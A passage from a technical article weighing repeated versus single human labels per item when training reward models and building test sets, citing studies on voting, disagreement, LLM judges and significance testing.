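Voting causes the same overconfidence in other models, but here it can affect the chatbot's behavior. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving far from its original behavior while it learns to earn high scores. In the standard solution, given in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026), the ideal chatbot multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the chatbot should give A in 69% of the cases where it gives one of the two. The inflated gaps raise that to 77% with three votes and 82% with five.

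A developer could offset most of this with a stronger penalty, but not all of it, because voting doesn't multiply every gap by the same number. Five votes multiply the gap by 1.9 when 60% of people prefer A and by 2.2 when 90% do, so strong preferences gain weight relative to weak ones.

Voting can also change which answer gets the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability of winning against the other answers. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.) Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B and C with 60% of the votes each, and B beats C with all of them:

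| Labels in the training data | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Majority of three | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Majority of five | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

B ranks first with individual labels, but A ranks first with five votes. Either ranking is defensible, because A is the favorite of most people but the last choice of 40%. A team that uses voting is choosing between these rankings, probably without meaning to. It can avoid both this and the inflated gaps by training on every label separately.

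### When a repeat is worth as much as a new pair

A few labels on one pair give a poor estimate of the reward gap between its two responses. If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is 0.41 in log-odds, but an estimate from three labels has a standard error of about 1.2. A reward model therefore has to learn the size of the gap from many similar pairs, whether or not each one has several labels.

In the simplest kind of reward model, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Training is then logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. If d is the list of differences, one label adds this much information about the weights:

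$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}.$$

As in Cheng and colleagues' results, if the formula is right, a second label on the pair is worth exactly as much as a label on a new pair with the same differences and split. But it teaches the model only about features that differ between the two answers. If a pair contains a long answer and a short one that are equally accurate, even a thousand labels on it won't show how much people care about accuracy.

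Real pairs also have peculiarities that the features don't capture, such as a joke that most people happen to like, and these affect every label on the pair. Suppose they shift the gap by a typical amount of 0.5 from pair to pair. Then 1,000 near-even pairs with three separate labels each would give estimates with roughly 11% more variance than 3,000 such pairs with one label each. If the typical shift is 1, the variance would be about 39% higher. These losses are modest because a single label on a close pair is so noisy. Repetition probably does more harm by reducing the number of prompts the team covers.

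*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) shows how much accuracy a reward model can lose without new comparisons. It describes training chatbots that play characters in social apps, with new batches of comparisons every month or two. A reward model trained on the batches up to November 2024 predicted 61.9% of the preferences in the December batch. Adding December's data raised that to 74.2%. On conversations where people chatted with the model, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. The later data did little for accuracy on the oldest batch, so each batch seems to have contained preferences that the others didn't, and more labels on the November pairs could hardly have supplied those found in December.

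A team can also get more from its budget by choosing pairs carefully. Because answers cost little to generate, Han and colleagues propose generating many for each prompt and using the information formula to choose which pairs to label. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's comparisons, this took fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs. Their theory allows repeats because it treats every label as an independent draw, and the method may select a very informative pair twice.

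In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated labelers comparing 100 items, each with a hidden score. Pairing items whose outcome was hard to predict recovered the scores with fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. Because 100 items form only 4,950 different pairs, random pairing had to repeat many. The saving would probably be smaller for chatbots, since people rarely compare answers to different prompts. Uncertainty alone also isn't enough for choosing pairs, because two nearly identical answers split labelers evenly but have almost no difference to learn from.

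### One label or three on users' chats

*CharacterFlywheel* also comes close to a direct test of repeated labeling. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample from user traffic, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the results. The table gives accuracy on test pairs where all three annotators agreed, for a model that scores each answer alone and one that reads both answers together:

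| Training data | Labels bought per pair | Scores answers alone | Reads both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 0 | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Every pair, one label drawn at random | 1 | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Every pair, all three labels | 3 | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Only pairs with a unanimous verdict | 3 | 70.9% | 72.9% |

The trained models are within a percentage point of one another, but adding second and third labels tripled the labeling cost. The same money could have bought single labels for three times as many pairs. The experiment therefore favors single labeling, even though it didn't compare the strategies at equal cost.

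The test pairs were unanimous and therefore easy, so extra labels might have helped on close calls without changing these scores. The researchers didn't try majority voting. They caution that how engaging people find a chat is a matter of taste, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

### Selecting pairs by agreement

A team that has paid for several labels per pair can use them to decide which pairs to keep. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tried this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using OpenAI's summary comparisons, some of which had many labels. In one comparison, 22 people split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about a road trip, while in another all 22 preferred the same summary.

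Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest agreement, a set matching the original data's spread of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a reward model with 13 billion weights on each set. The set matching the original spread gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 test comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

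They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. These are rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the summaries exactly as the experts did:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
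| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on pairs with high agreement helped the model detect factual errors, but it helped less with coherence and relevance. People probably agree most when one summary has an obvious fault, so a model trained only on such pairs sees few examples of finer distinctions. The random sample did best on average across the four qualities. It is also the only set a team could assemble without first buying several labels per pair, which makes filtering by agreement look like poor value here.

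Reward models can help find bad labels without a second person. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked comparisons by how much higher reward models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, on average. In the bottom tenth, the models scored the rejected answer higher, and the researchers concluded that most of those labels were wrong. Reversing or softening them reduced the harm they did. The method is cheap, but it assumes that the reward models are right when they disagree with a person.

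### Pairs that divide people

A team can also train on soft labels instead of voting or filtering. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes these labels from either several raters' votes or a model's scores. Soft labels from votes avoid inflated gaps, but with the usual log loss they provide no more information than the separate labels would.

Whether the split on a pair is worth learning depends on why people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several judgments per pair. People clearly diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely reasons, often more than one per pair. The most common was answer length, recorded for 38% of the MultiPref sample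 and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one pair has a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Ambiguous prompts came up in about a fifth of the sampled pairs, and errors in the answers came up in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than labeling mistakes. Their evidence shows that reasonable people could disagree about these pairs. But nobody asked the labelers to judge the same pairs again, so it doesn't show that their tastes were stable.

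They also trained reward models on majority answers and on all the labels, starting from a language model with eight billion weights. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority answers gave that choice an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. Those probabilities correspond to reward gaps of 1.32 and 0.71, so voting widened the gap, as the theory predicts. The higher probability is closer to the truth for these pairs, since people agreed on them. But each model gave similar gaps to pairs on which people disagreed.

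Even a perfect Bradley-Terry model couldn't fully separate the two. A gap of zero may mean that everyone finds the answers equally good, or that half the people love A and half love B. Distributional reward models address this by giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ that reflects how much people differ about it. The probability that someone prefers A is then

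$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair can't determine both the means and the spreads, because doubling all of them leaves the probability unchanged. The version by Zhang and colleagues also uses ties and the labelers' ratings of how much better an answer is, which help to pin down the spread.

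The table compares these models on 500 test pairs from each dataset. Detection is the probability that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority answers | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
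| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Keeping all the labels didn't help an ordinary reward model predict preferences or spot disagreement. Changing the type of model did help, though with a detection score of 0.65, the new model still makes many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that once such a model exists, using it costs less than buying several labels for every new pair. As a compromise, a team could buy repeated labels for one moderate dataset, train a model on it to recognize divisive pairs, and label everything else once.

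Reward models may be able to detect conflicting preferences without repeated labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained distributional models on Anthropic's comparisons, apparently labeled once each, without marking which labels were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. In the version that predicts a mean and a spread, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The lower figure shows that the models had detected the conflict between the two kinds of labels.

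The spread also helped when the researchers tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. For the distributional model that gives each possible score a probability, the rate was 32%, but it fell to 13% when each answer was judged by the bottom of its range. Accuracy at predicting helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

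No amount of labeling can show how much is at stake for the people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, but the few who need the grants would benefit greatly. More votes would measure the split more precisely, but a mild annoyance would still count as much as a missed education.

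### Measuring the strength of a preference

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, might capture how strong a preference is without extra labels. It uses response times and other signs of preference strength to train the reward model to give larger reward gaps to stronger preferences.

Response times had helped in simulations, but they didn't help on MultiPref, which used human labelers. The labelers also gave ratings and wrote justifications, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took. Their ratings of how strongly they preferred a response raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Only the agreement among four labelers per pair clearly improved the score, by 3.0 points.

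With that signal, ResponseRank matched ordinary training's score using about 30% fewer pairs. But labeling 700 pairs four times takes 2,800 labels, enough to label 2,800 pairs once. So far, no cheaper signal has clearly worked on human data. The method is therefore useful when a team already has repeated labels, but it is a weak reason to buy them.

### Better labels without more votes

The Skywork-Reward-V2 results seem to contradict the case for more data. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of their dataset, the reward model did no better than the one they started with, but adding curated pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that early version, were enough for a model with eight billion weights to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

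Curation isn't the same as redundancy, however. The project removed doubtful pairs, reversed labels that looked wrong, and looked for new pairs similar to those that the reward model misjudged. Its human labelers checked facts with search engines and had language models run code. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues compared ways for people to recheck existing pairs:

| What the labelers had to work with | Gain in average benchmark score |
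|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | +3.2 |

The first row is close to a plain second opinion. Its gain is smaller than the differences between the three groups of pairs before rechecking, which were as large as 0.6 points. In a related test, the team kept pairs according to the combined repeated verdicts of several language models, which raised the score by 0.1. Helping one person judge well was a better use of the money than adding another quick judgment.

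Adding more uncurated data didn't help, partly because language models had labeled much of it, and their errors don't average out as random ones do. More data did help once Liu and colleagues had corrected labels. Training on the 26 million curated pairs gave an average of 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised it to 88.6.

### Asking a language model again

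Language models' verdicts vary because a model normally picks each word partly at random, and repetition averages out that variation. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs matched human judgments better than a single run did on average. Turning off the randomness also made verdicts consistent but lowered accuracy.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, across 29 tasks, it took an average of 11 verdicts from a model for their majority to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. But the majority of 50 shows only which answer the model tends to choose, so if the model is biased toward long answers, repeating the judgment won't correct that bias.

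Combining repeated judgments improves accuracy only slightly. In results that Liu and colleagues compiled for J1, a language model trained as a judge, taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised agreement with human preferences from 66.3% to 67.0% for the larger version and from 60.3% to 60.6% for the smaller. On questions with checkable answers, the larger version gained 0.8 points and the smaller gained 2.7.

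Several studies have measured how strongly judges' errors correlate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) covers repeated verdicts from the same model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers ten different judges on preference pairs. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product data, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges classified texts. The last column applies the earlier formula for correlated labels:

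| Source | Verdicts | Error correlation | Equivalent independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Judge Changes*, Qwen3 models | 9 from one model | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |
| *When the Judge Changes*, MiniMax models | 9 from one model | 0.66–0.71 | about 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 judges | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

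Judgments from different models are better than repeated judgments from one model, but different models still share many mistakes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the texts. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such texts in the whole set would have been less than one. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) likewise reports that groups of three different models reduced bias more than groups in which a model could appear twice.

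If a team asks the same model again, it should at least swap the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes*, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict after a swap 32% of the time, and the MiniMax models 12% to 15% of the time. A team could also take one verdict per item but rotate the judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that this gave the most stable benchmark scores at every budget, because the judges' individual biases partly cancelled. Rotation might work for training labels too, though a reward model would still learn any bias the judges share.

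Model judges also tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. One tested by Zhang and colleagues did so on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. A reward model trained on such verdicts would have little way to learn which pairs of responses should get similar scores.

### Where the disagreement lies

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some support for labeling more items. In its simulation, 300,000 comparisons had one label each, and 33.6% of the labels differed from what error-free labelers would have given. The predicted relation between model size and performance still held, though less neatly, and the paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons. The simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which is the most favorable case for single labels, whereas the uncurated Skywork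 data is closer to the worst case.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends that labelers pick the best of several answers when human labels are scarce, which makes each comparison more informative. When labels are cheap, it recommends collecting more comparisons. The paper understates how many comparisons the first option requires, because it counts each round of a knockout tournament as one comparison. Finding the best of eight answers takes three rounds but seven comparisons. Still, seven comparisons involving eight different answers probably teach a reward model more than seven judgments of one pair.

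Zhang and colleagues want reward models to preserve disagreement, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of it isn't worth preserving. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that a model should learn. But a labeler who has no opinion, or who reacts to the order of the answers, can produce the same 75%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same reward gap of 1.1 in every case. Telling these cases apart would again require a second judgment from the same person, with the answers swapped.

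None of these experiments settles which option is better at equal cost. A direct test would draw pairs from one source and train one reward model on 10,000 pairs with three separate labels each and another on 30,000 pairs with one label each. It would then train a chatbot with each reward model and have new people compare the two chatbots. It would need to include factual questions as well as matters of taste, since *CharacterFlywheel* tested only taste. This work also doesn't test how inflated gaps affect a finished chatbot. The effect may be small if developers already adjust the penalty β by trial and error.

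## Do test sets need more labels per item than training sets?

Developers often collect more labels per item for a test set than for a training set. Dorner and Hardt cite several examples, including MNLI and the chest X-rays of VinDr-CXR. One reason to do this is that a model can average out random errors across many training items, while every wrong test label affects the score directly. Even so, Dorner and Hardt conclude that the extra labels waste money if the team only wants to know which of two models is better.

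### Wrong labels lower the scores but keep the order

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with true accuracies of 90% and 95%. The test labels are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of the models' errors. A model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. The weaker model therefore scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the stronger one scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%.

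For a model with true accuracy a, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,a.$$

As long as p is above one half, a more accurate model has a higher expected score. The difference between two models shrinks by 2p − 1, just as the gap between photographs with and without awnings did. Here are the expected scores of the two models with different labels:

| Test labels | 90% model | 95% model | Gap in points |
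|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| One label, p = 0.9 | 82.0% | 86.0% | 4.0 |
| Majority of three, p = 0.9 | 87.8% | 92.5% | 4.7 |
| One label, p = 0.7 | 66.0% | 68.0% | 2.0 |
| Majority of three, p = 0.7 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 2.8 |

Voting moves the scores toward the truth, but with poor labelers they are still far too low. A team that knows p can instead correct the score by solving the formula for a:

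$$a = \frac{\text{score} - (1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

If p = 0.9, a measured score of 86% is corrected to (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80, or 95%. The correction magnifies chance variation because it divides by 2p − 1. Single labels still give a slightly more precise estimate than majority votes if p is known exactly. With 3,000 labels, p = 0.7 and a true accuracy of 90%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with single labels and 2.5 with majority votes of three.

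A team has to estimate p. If its labelers are right 90% of the time, labeling 300 items twice could give an estimate between about 0.87 and 0.93. A score of 86% would then correspond to a true accuracy between 92% and 99%. Taking the majority of three labels per item narrows that range to between 94% and 97%, given the same uncertainty about p. Voting therefore has some value for a team that needs an exact accuracy figure but has only a rough estimate of p.

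The correction also fails if the model and the labelers make the same mistakes. When both label a mural as a storefront, the model's wrong answer counts as correct, so its corrected accuracy will be too high.

### Which of two models is better?

To study rankings, Dorner and Hardt define a gap indicator for each test item. It is +1 if only the better model's answer matches the label, −1 if only the worse model's answer matches, and 0 if the models give the same answer. The indicator's average over the test set equals the better model's score minus the worse model's, so the test ranks the better model first whenever this average is positive.

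Let a be the worse model's accuracy and a + ε the better one's. If both models and the labelers err independently, then

$$P(+1) = p\,\varepsilon + a(1-a-\varepsilon), \qquad P(-1) = (1-p)\,\varepsilon + a(1-a-\varepsilon),$$

and the average is (2p − 1)ε. For the models with accuracies of 90% and 95% and labels with p = 0.9, the indicator is +1 on 9% of items, −1 on 5% and 0 on the remaining 86%. The average is 0.04, which is the 4-point gap in the table.

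Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the better model fails to come out ahead on n items to at most

$$e^{-n(2p-1)^2\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The exponent contains the squared-signal measure, so the limit is always lower for single labels than for votes at the same cost. But this comparison can mislead because the limit is loose. It ignores that the indicator is usually zero, which makes the sum much less variable.

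Cramér's theorem, a result about the probability of very unlikely outcomes, gives the exact rate at which this chance falls as the test set grows. For the gap indicator, the chance of a mistake is at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{P(+1)\,P(-1)} + P(0)\right)^n,$$

and for large n it shrinks at this exponential rate. The table compares the two limits with the approximate chance that the worse model ties or wins, using the same two models and a budget of 600 labels with p = 0.9:

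| | 600 items, one label | 200 items, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's limit | 62% | 80% |
| Cramér's limit | 3.0% | 19% |
| Approximate chance of a mistake | 0.5% | 4% |

Both limits are too high, but Cramér's falls at the right rate, so a faster rate for single labels does prove that they are eventually better. When p is 0.5, the labels contain no information, so the rate is zero with or without voting. Dorner and Hardt show that as p rises, the rate per label always rises faster with single labels than with voting. One label per item is therefore the best way to identify the better of two yes-or-no classifiers once the budget is large enough.

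The advantage matters more when a test compares many models, because each additional model adds another chance of picking the wrong one. Suppose one model is 85% accurate, its rivals are 75% accurate, and labels are right 75% of the time. With 1,500 single labels, Cramér's limit guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 models. With 500 majorities of three, it guarantees that chance for only about three models. Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee a 95% chance of choosing correctly between even two models with either set of labels.

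### How far the result extends

The theorem doesn't give the budget at which single labeling becomes best. To check smaller tests, Dorner and Hardt calculated the probabilities for nearly five billion settings, covering test sets of 1 to 1,001 items and many combinations of labeler and model accuracy. Whenever the theorem's assumptions held, single labels did at least as well as votes, apart from differences of about one part in a trillion that were probably rounding errors. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds at every budget, but they haven't proved it.

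The main assumption is that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right. This is often plausible, because items that a good model misses tend to be hard for people too.

This assumption can fail if the worse model has learned the labelers' mistakes. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of items and only the worse model is right on 4%. Labelers are right 70% of the time on the first group and 95% of the time on the second. With single labels, the worse model scores 1.2 points higher on average, and a bigger test set only makes that result more certain. Three votes per item reduce its lead to 0.5 points, and seven put the better model 0.5 points ahead. If labelers were wrong more often than right on the first group, voting would make the problem worse. Single labels still did better, however, in two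 thirds of the settings that violated the assumption.

Expensive items are another exception, for the same reason as in training. If a specialist has to write a new problem for each test item, a few more labels per item may cost little by comparison.

Dorner and Hardt also assume that the right answer is the one most people in the labeling pool would give. Before building the test set, they recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small sample to find confusing instructions and choose suitable labelers, and then collecting one label per item for the test set itself.

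### The case for a hundred ratings per item

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics, and that the best number under a fixed budget can be as high as 100.

No existing dataset has enough ratings to test this directly, so the researchers built a simulator. They fitted statistical distributions to seven datasets, including toxic comments, product reviews and tweets about Brexit, and generated new ratings from them. In each simulation, model A drew its ratings from the same distribution as the people. Model B's typical rating on each item was too high or too low by a random amount of up to ε. The people and both models each gave k ratings per item. The researchers then checked whether the test showed a statistically significant difference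 between the models.

The main metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human raters' mean. With the smaller difference between models (ε = 0.1), the smallest budget that gave a significant result for toxic comments was 2,000 human ratings, with 100 on each of 20 items. One hundred ratings per item worked best on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, a hate-speech dataset, 10 worked best, and when the models differed more (ε = 0.2), a single rating on each of 200 items was enough.

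The researchers conclude that when the metric counts the items on which A beats B, it is better to label more items than to collect more ratings per item. But in their results for that metric at ε = 0.1, 100 ratings per item is also best on six of the seven datasets.

Repeated ratings help here because model B's errors go in both directions. If B rates half the items too high and half too low, its overall average can match the people's exactly. The test therefore has to detect the errors item by item, and a single rating gives very little information about one item's mean.

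A simplified example shows the size of the effect. People's ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 0.2, model B's typical rating is off by 0.1 on every item, and A's is exactly right. The table gives the difference between the models' mean absolute errors for a budget of 1,000 human ratings:

| | 1,000 items, 1 rating | 100 items, 10 ratings | 10 items, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.077 |
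| Difference in standard errors, models rate as often as people | 2.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Difference in standard errors, models' means known exactly | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.4 |

With one rating per item, random variation hides most of B's error. Increasing to 100 ratings makes the expected difference more than five times as large and each item's result far less variable.

But much of this benefit comes from taking more ratings from the models, which usually costs far less than asking people. The last row shows that single human ratings do much better if the team runs each model often enough to know its mean rating on every item. If the team also used squared distances instead of absolute ones, the difference would be about 7.9 standard errors in all three columns, because only the total number of human ratings would matter.

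The example also makes B equally wrong on every item. If a few items accounted for most of its errors, a test of ten items could easily miss them.

### The best number depends on the metric

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical answers, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". It compared accuracy, which checks whether a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer, with metrics that compare how often each answer was given. One of these metrics, total variation, is the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match the other.

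The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant difference, with the best number of labels per item at that budget. The number of items follows from dividing the two:

| Dataset | Possible answers | Accuracy: budget, labels per item | Total variation: budget, labels per item | Items for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 | about 8 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 3 | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 | about 6 |
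| Offensive posts (D3code) | 2 | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 | about 7 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250, 1 | 250, 40 | about 6 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500, 100 | 250, 240 | about 1 |

For accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best on four of the five datasets, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. For total variation, the best number was between 40 and 240 labels per item. Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough to account for disagreement, usually with more than ten labels per item.

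The small item counts in the last column make these results hard to use as a plan for a test set. Six or eight comments, or a single tweet, can't represent the range of what people post online. So few items are enough in the simulator because it draws every item from the same simple distribution, and model B's answers are worse in the same general way on all of them. A real model might do well on insults and badly on sarcasm, and a test would need many items of both kinds to show that.

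Other results in the same study suggest a smaller advantage from repetition. In one set of simulations on toxic comments with 2,500 labels, the better model scored better on total variation 86% of the time with one label per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. On the five datasets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight labels per item. The advice to collect a hundred labels depends partly on using statistical significance as the goal.

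In simulations where one answer was more common than the others, the best number of labels per item for accuracy rose with the number of possible answers. It was 1 with two answers, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. With many possible answers, a few votes can reveal a clear favorite even if most people don't choose it. Dorner and Hardt's theorem covers only two answers, and they describe extending it to more as a hard open problem.

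### Raters who judge many items

Both simulators treat every rating as independent, but a strict rater tends to be strict on every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings from three datasets instead of fitting distributions. Where the data allowed it, they tracked who gave each rating. In DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. The toxicity data came in batches of 20 comments, and the same raters rated every comment in a batch.

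Model A's answers were those of other raters drawn from the data. Model B's were similar, but with a share of the answers changed at random. These are the smallest budgets that gave a significant difference when that share was 30%:

| Data | How the simulation chose raters | Accuracy: budget, labels per item | Mean absolute error: budget, labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Separately for each item | 5,000, 40 | 1,000, 40 |
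| DICES | The same people for all items | 5,000, 40 | 1,000, 100 |
| Toxic comments | Separately for each item | 500, 1 | 500, 9 |
| Toxic comments | The same people for each batch | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 20 |
| D3code | Separately for each item | 10,000, 100 | 1,000, 100 |

Taking raters' habits into account raised the required budget for toxic comments from 500 to 2,500 labels when the metric was accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 when it was mean absolute error. On DICES the budgets stayed the same, but the evidence against equal performance was weaker. A team that ignores these habits may therefore overestimate how certain its results are.

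The accuracy results for DICES and D3code seem to contradict Dorner and Hardt, since 40 or 100 labels per item did better than one. A likely reason is that these simulations also take a vote among each model's answers. In Dorner and Hardt's theory, a model gives one fixed answer per item, and voting affects only the labels.

Suppose 60% of people call a conversation unsafe, model A does so 60% of the time, and model B does so 57% of the time. If each gives one answer, A agrees with a person 52.0% of the time and B 51.4%, a gap of 0.6 points. If we instead take the majority of nine answers from the people and from each model, the gap is 3.1 points, about five times as large. The gap only has to triple to make up for having a ninth as many items. For a model that always gives the same answer to a conversation, taking the majority of the labels alone would not widen the gap enough to make up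 for the fewer items.

On toxic comments, one label per item remained best for accuracy. This may be partly because each comment had only five raters, so larger samples had to repeat the same people's answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters per item, its results resembled those for toxic comments.

### Majority answers and divided opinions

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, reconcile most of these findings by distinguishing what each test is meant to measure. They recommend adding items to test whether a model matches the majority answer, and adding raters per item to test whether it captures the range of opinion. For example, if 60% of people call a comment toxic and 40% do not, accuracy gives full credit to a model that says "toxic" every time, but a metric that compares distributions penalizes that model for being too certain.

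This is good advice for metrics that need an accurate split on each item, such as total variation. But a team can use single labels to compare how well two models predict disagreement, provided the models give probabilities. As in training, the average log loss is lowest for predictions that match how people split, so one label on each of many items is enough for the comparison. The team would still need repeated labels to find the items on which a model misjudges opinion.

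*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* gives some support for labeling more items even when the goal is to predict disagreement. The study uses some of a panel's votes to predict how the panel will vote, and it scores the predictions by log loss. In simulations on held-out data, spreading a fixed budget of votes across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets, and the difference was significant at 14. On one dataset of emotional conversations, the first additional vote on an item reduced the loss by 0.58 and the second by only 0.22. Because the task is forecasting votes rather than comparing models, the results don't directly refute the case for many raters per item.

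### One or two raters with a known error rate

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that very few labels per item could be enough even for estimating an exact figure. The study tested short descriptions, such as "lizard", of what individual neurons (small computing units) in image-recognition networks respond to. Paid workers marked the images that showed a lizard, and the researchers calculated how strongly those marks correlated with the neuron's activity.

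Labeling errors are a serious problem here because most concepts are rare. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard and workers are wrong 13% of the time, as they were in this study, they will correctly mark about 9 lizard images and wrongly mark about 129 others. Taking the majority of three labels per image would still leave about 46 images wrongly marked as lizards.

Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They showed workers more of the images that were likely to matter for the correlation, which cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30. They also used the known error rate to convert the workers' answers into a probability that the concept was present. If they start by assuming that 1% of images show a lizard, one yes raises the probability to 6% and two raise it to 31%. If the image-recognition model SigLIP puts the starting probability at 50%, one yes raises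 it to 87%.

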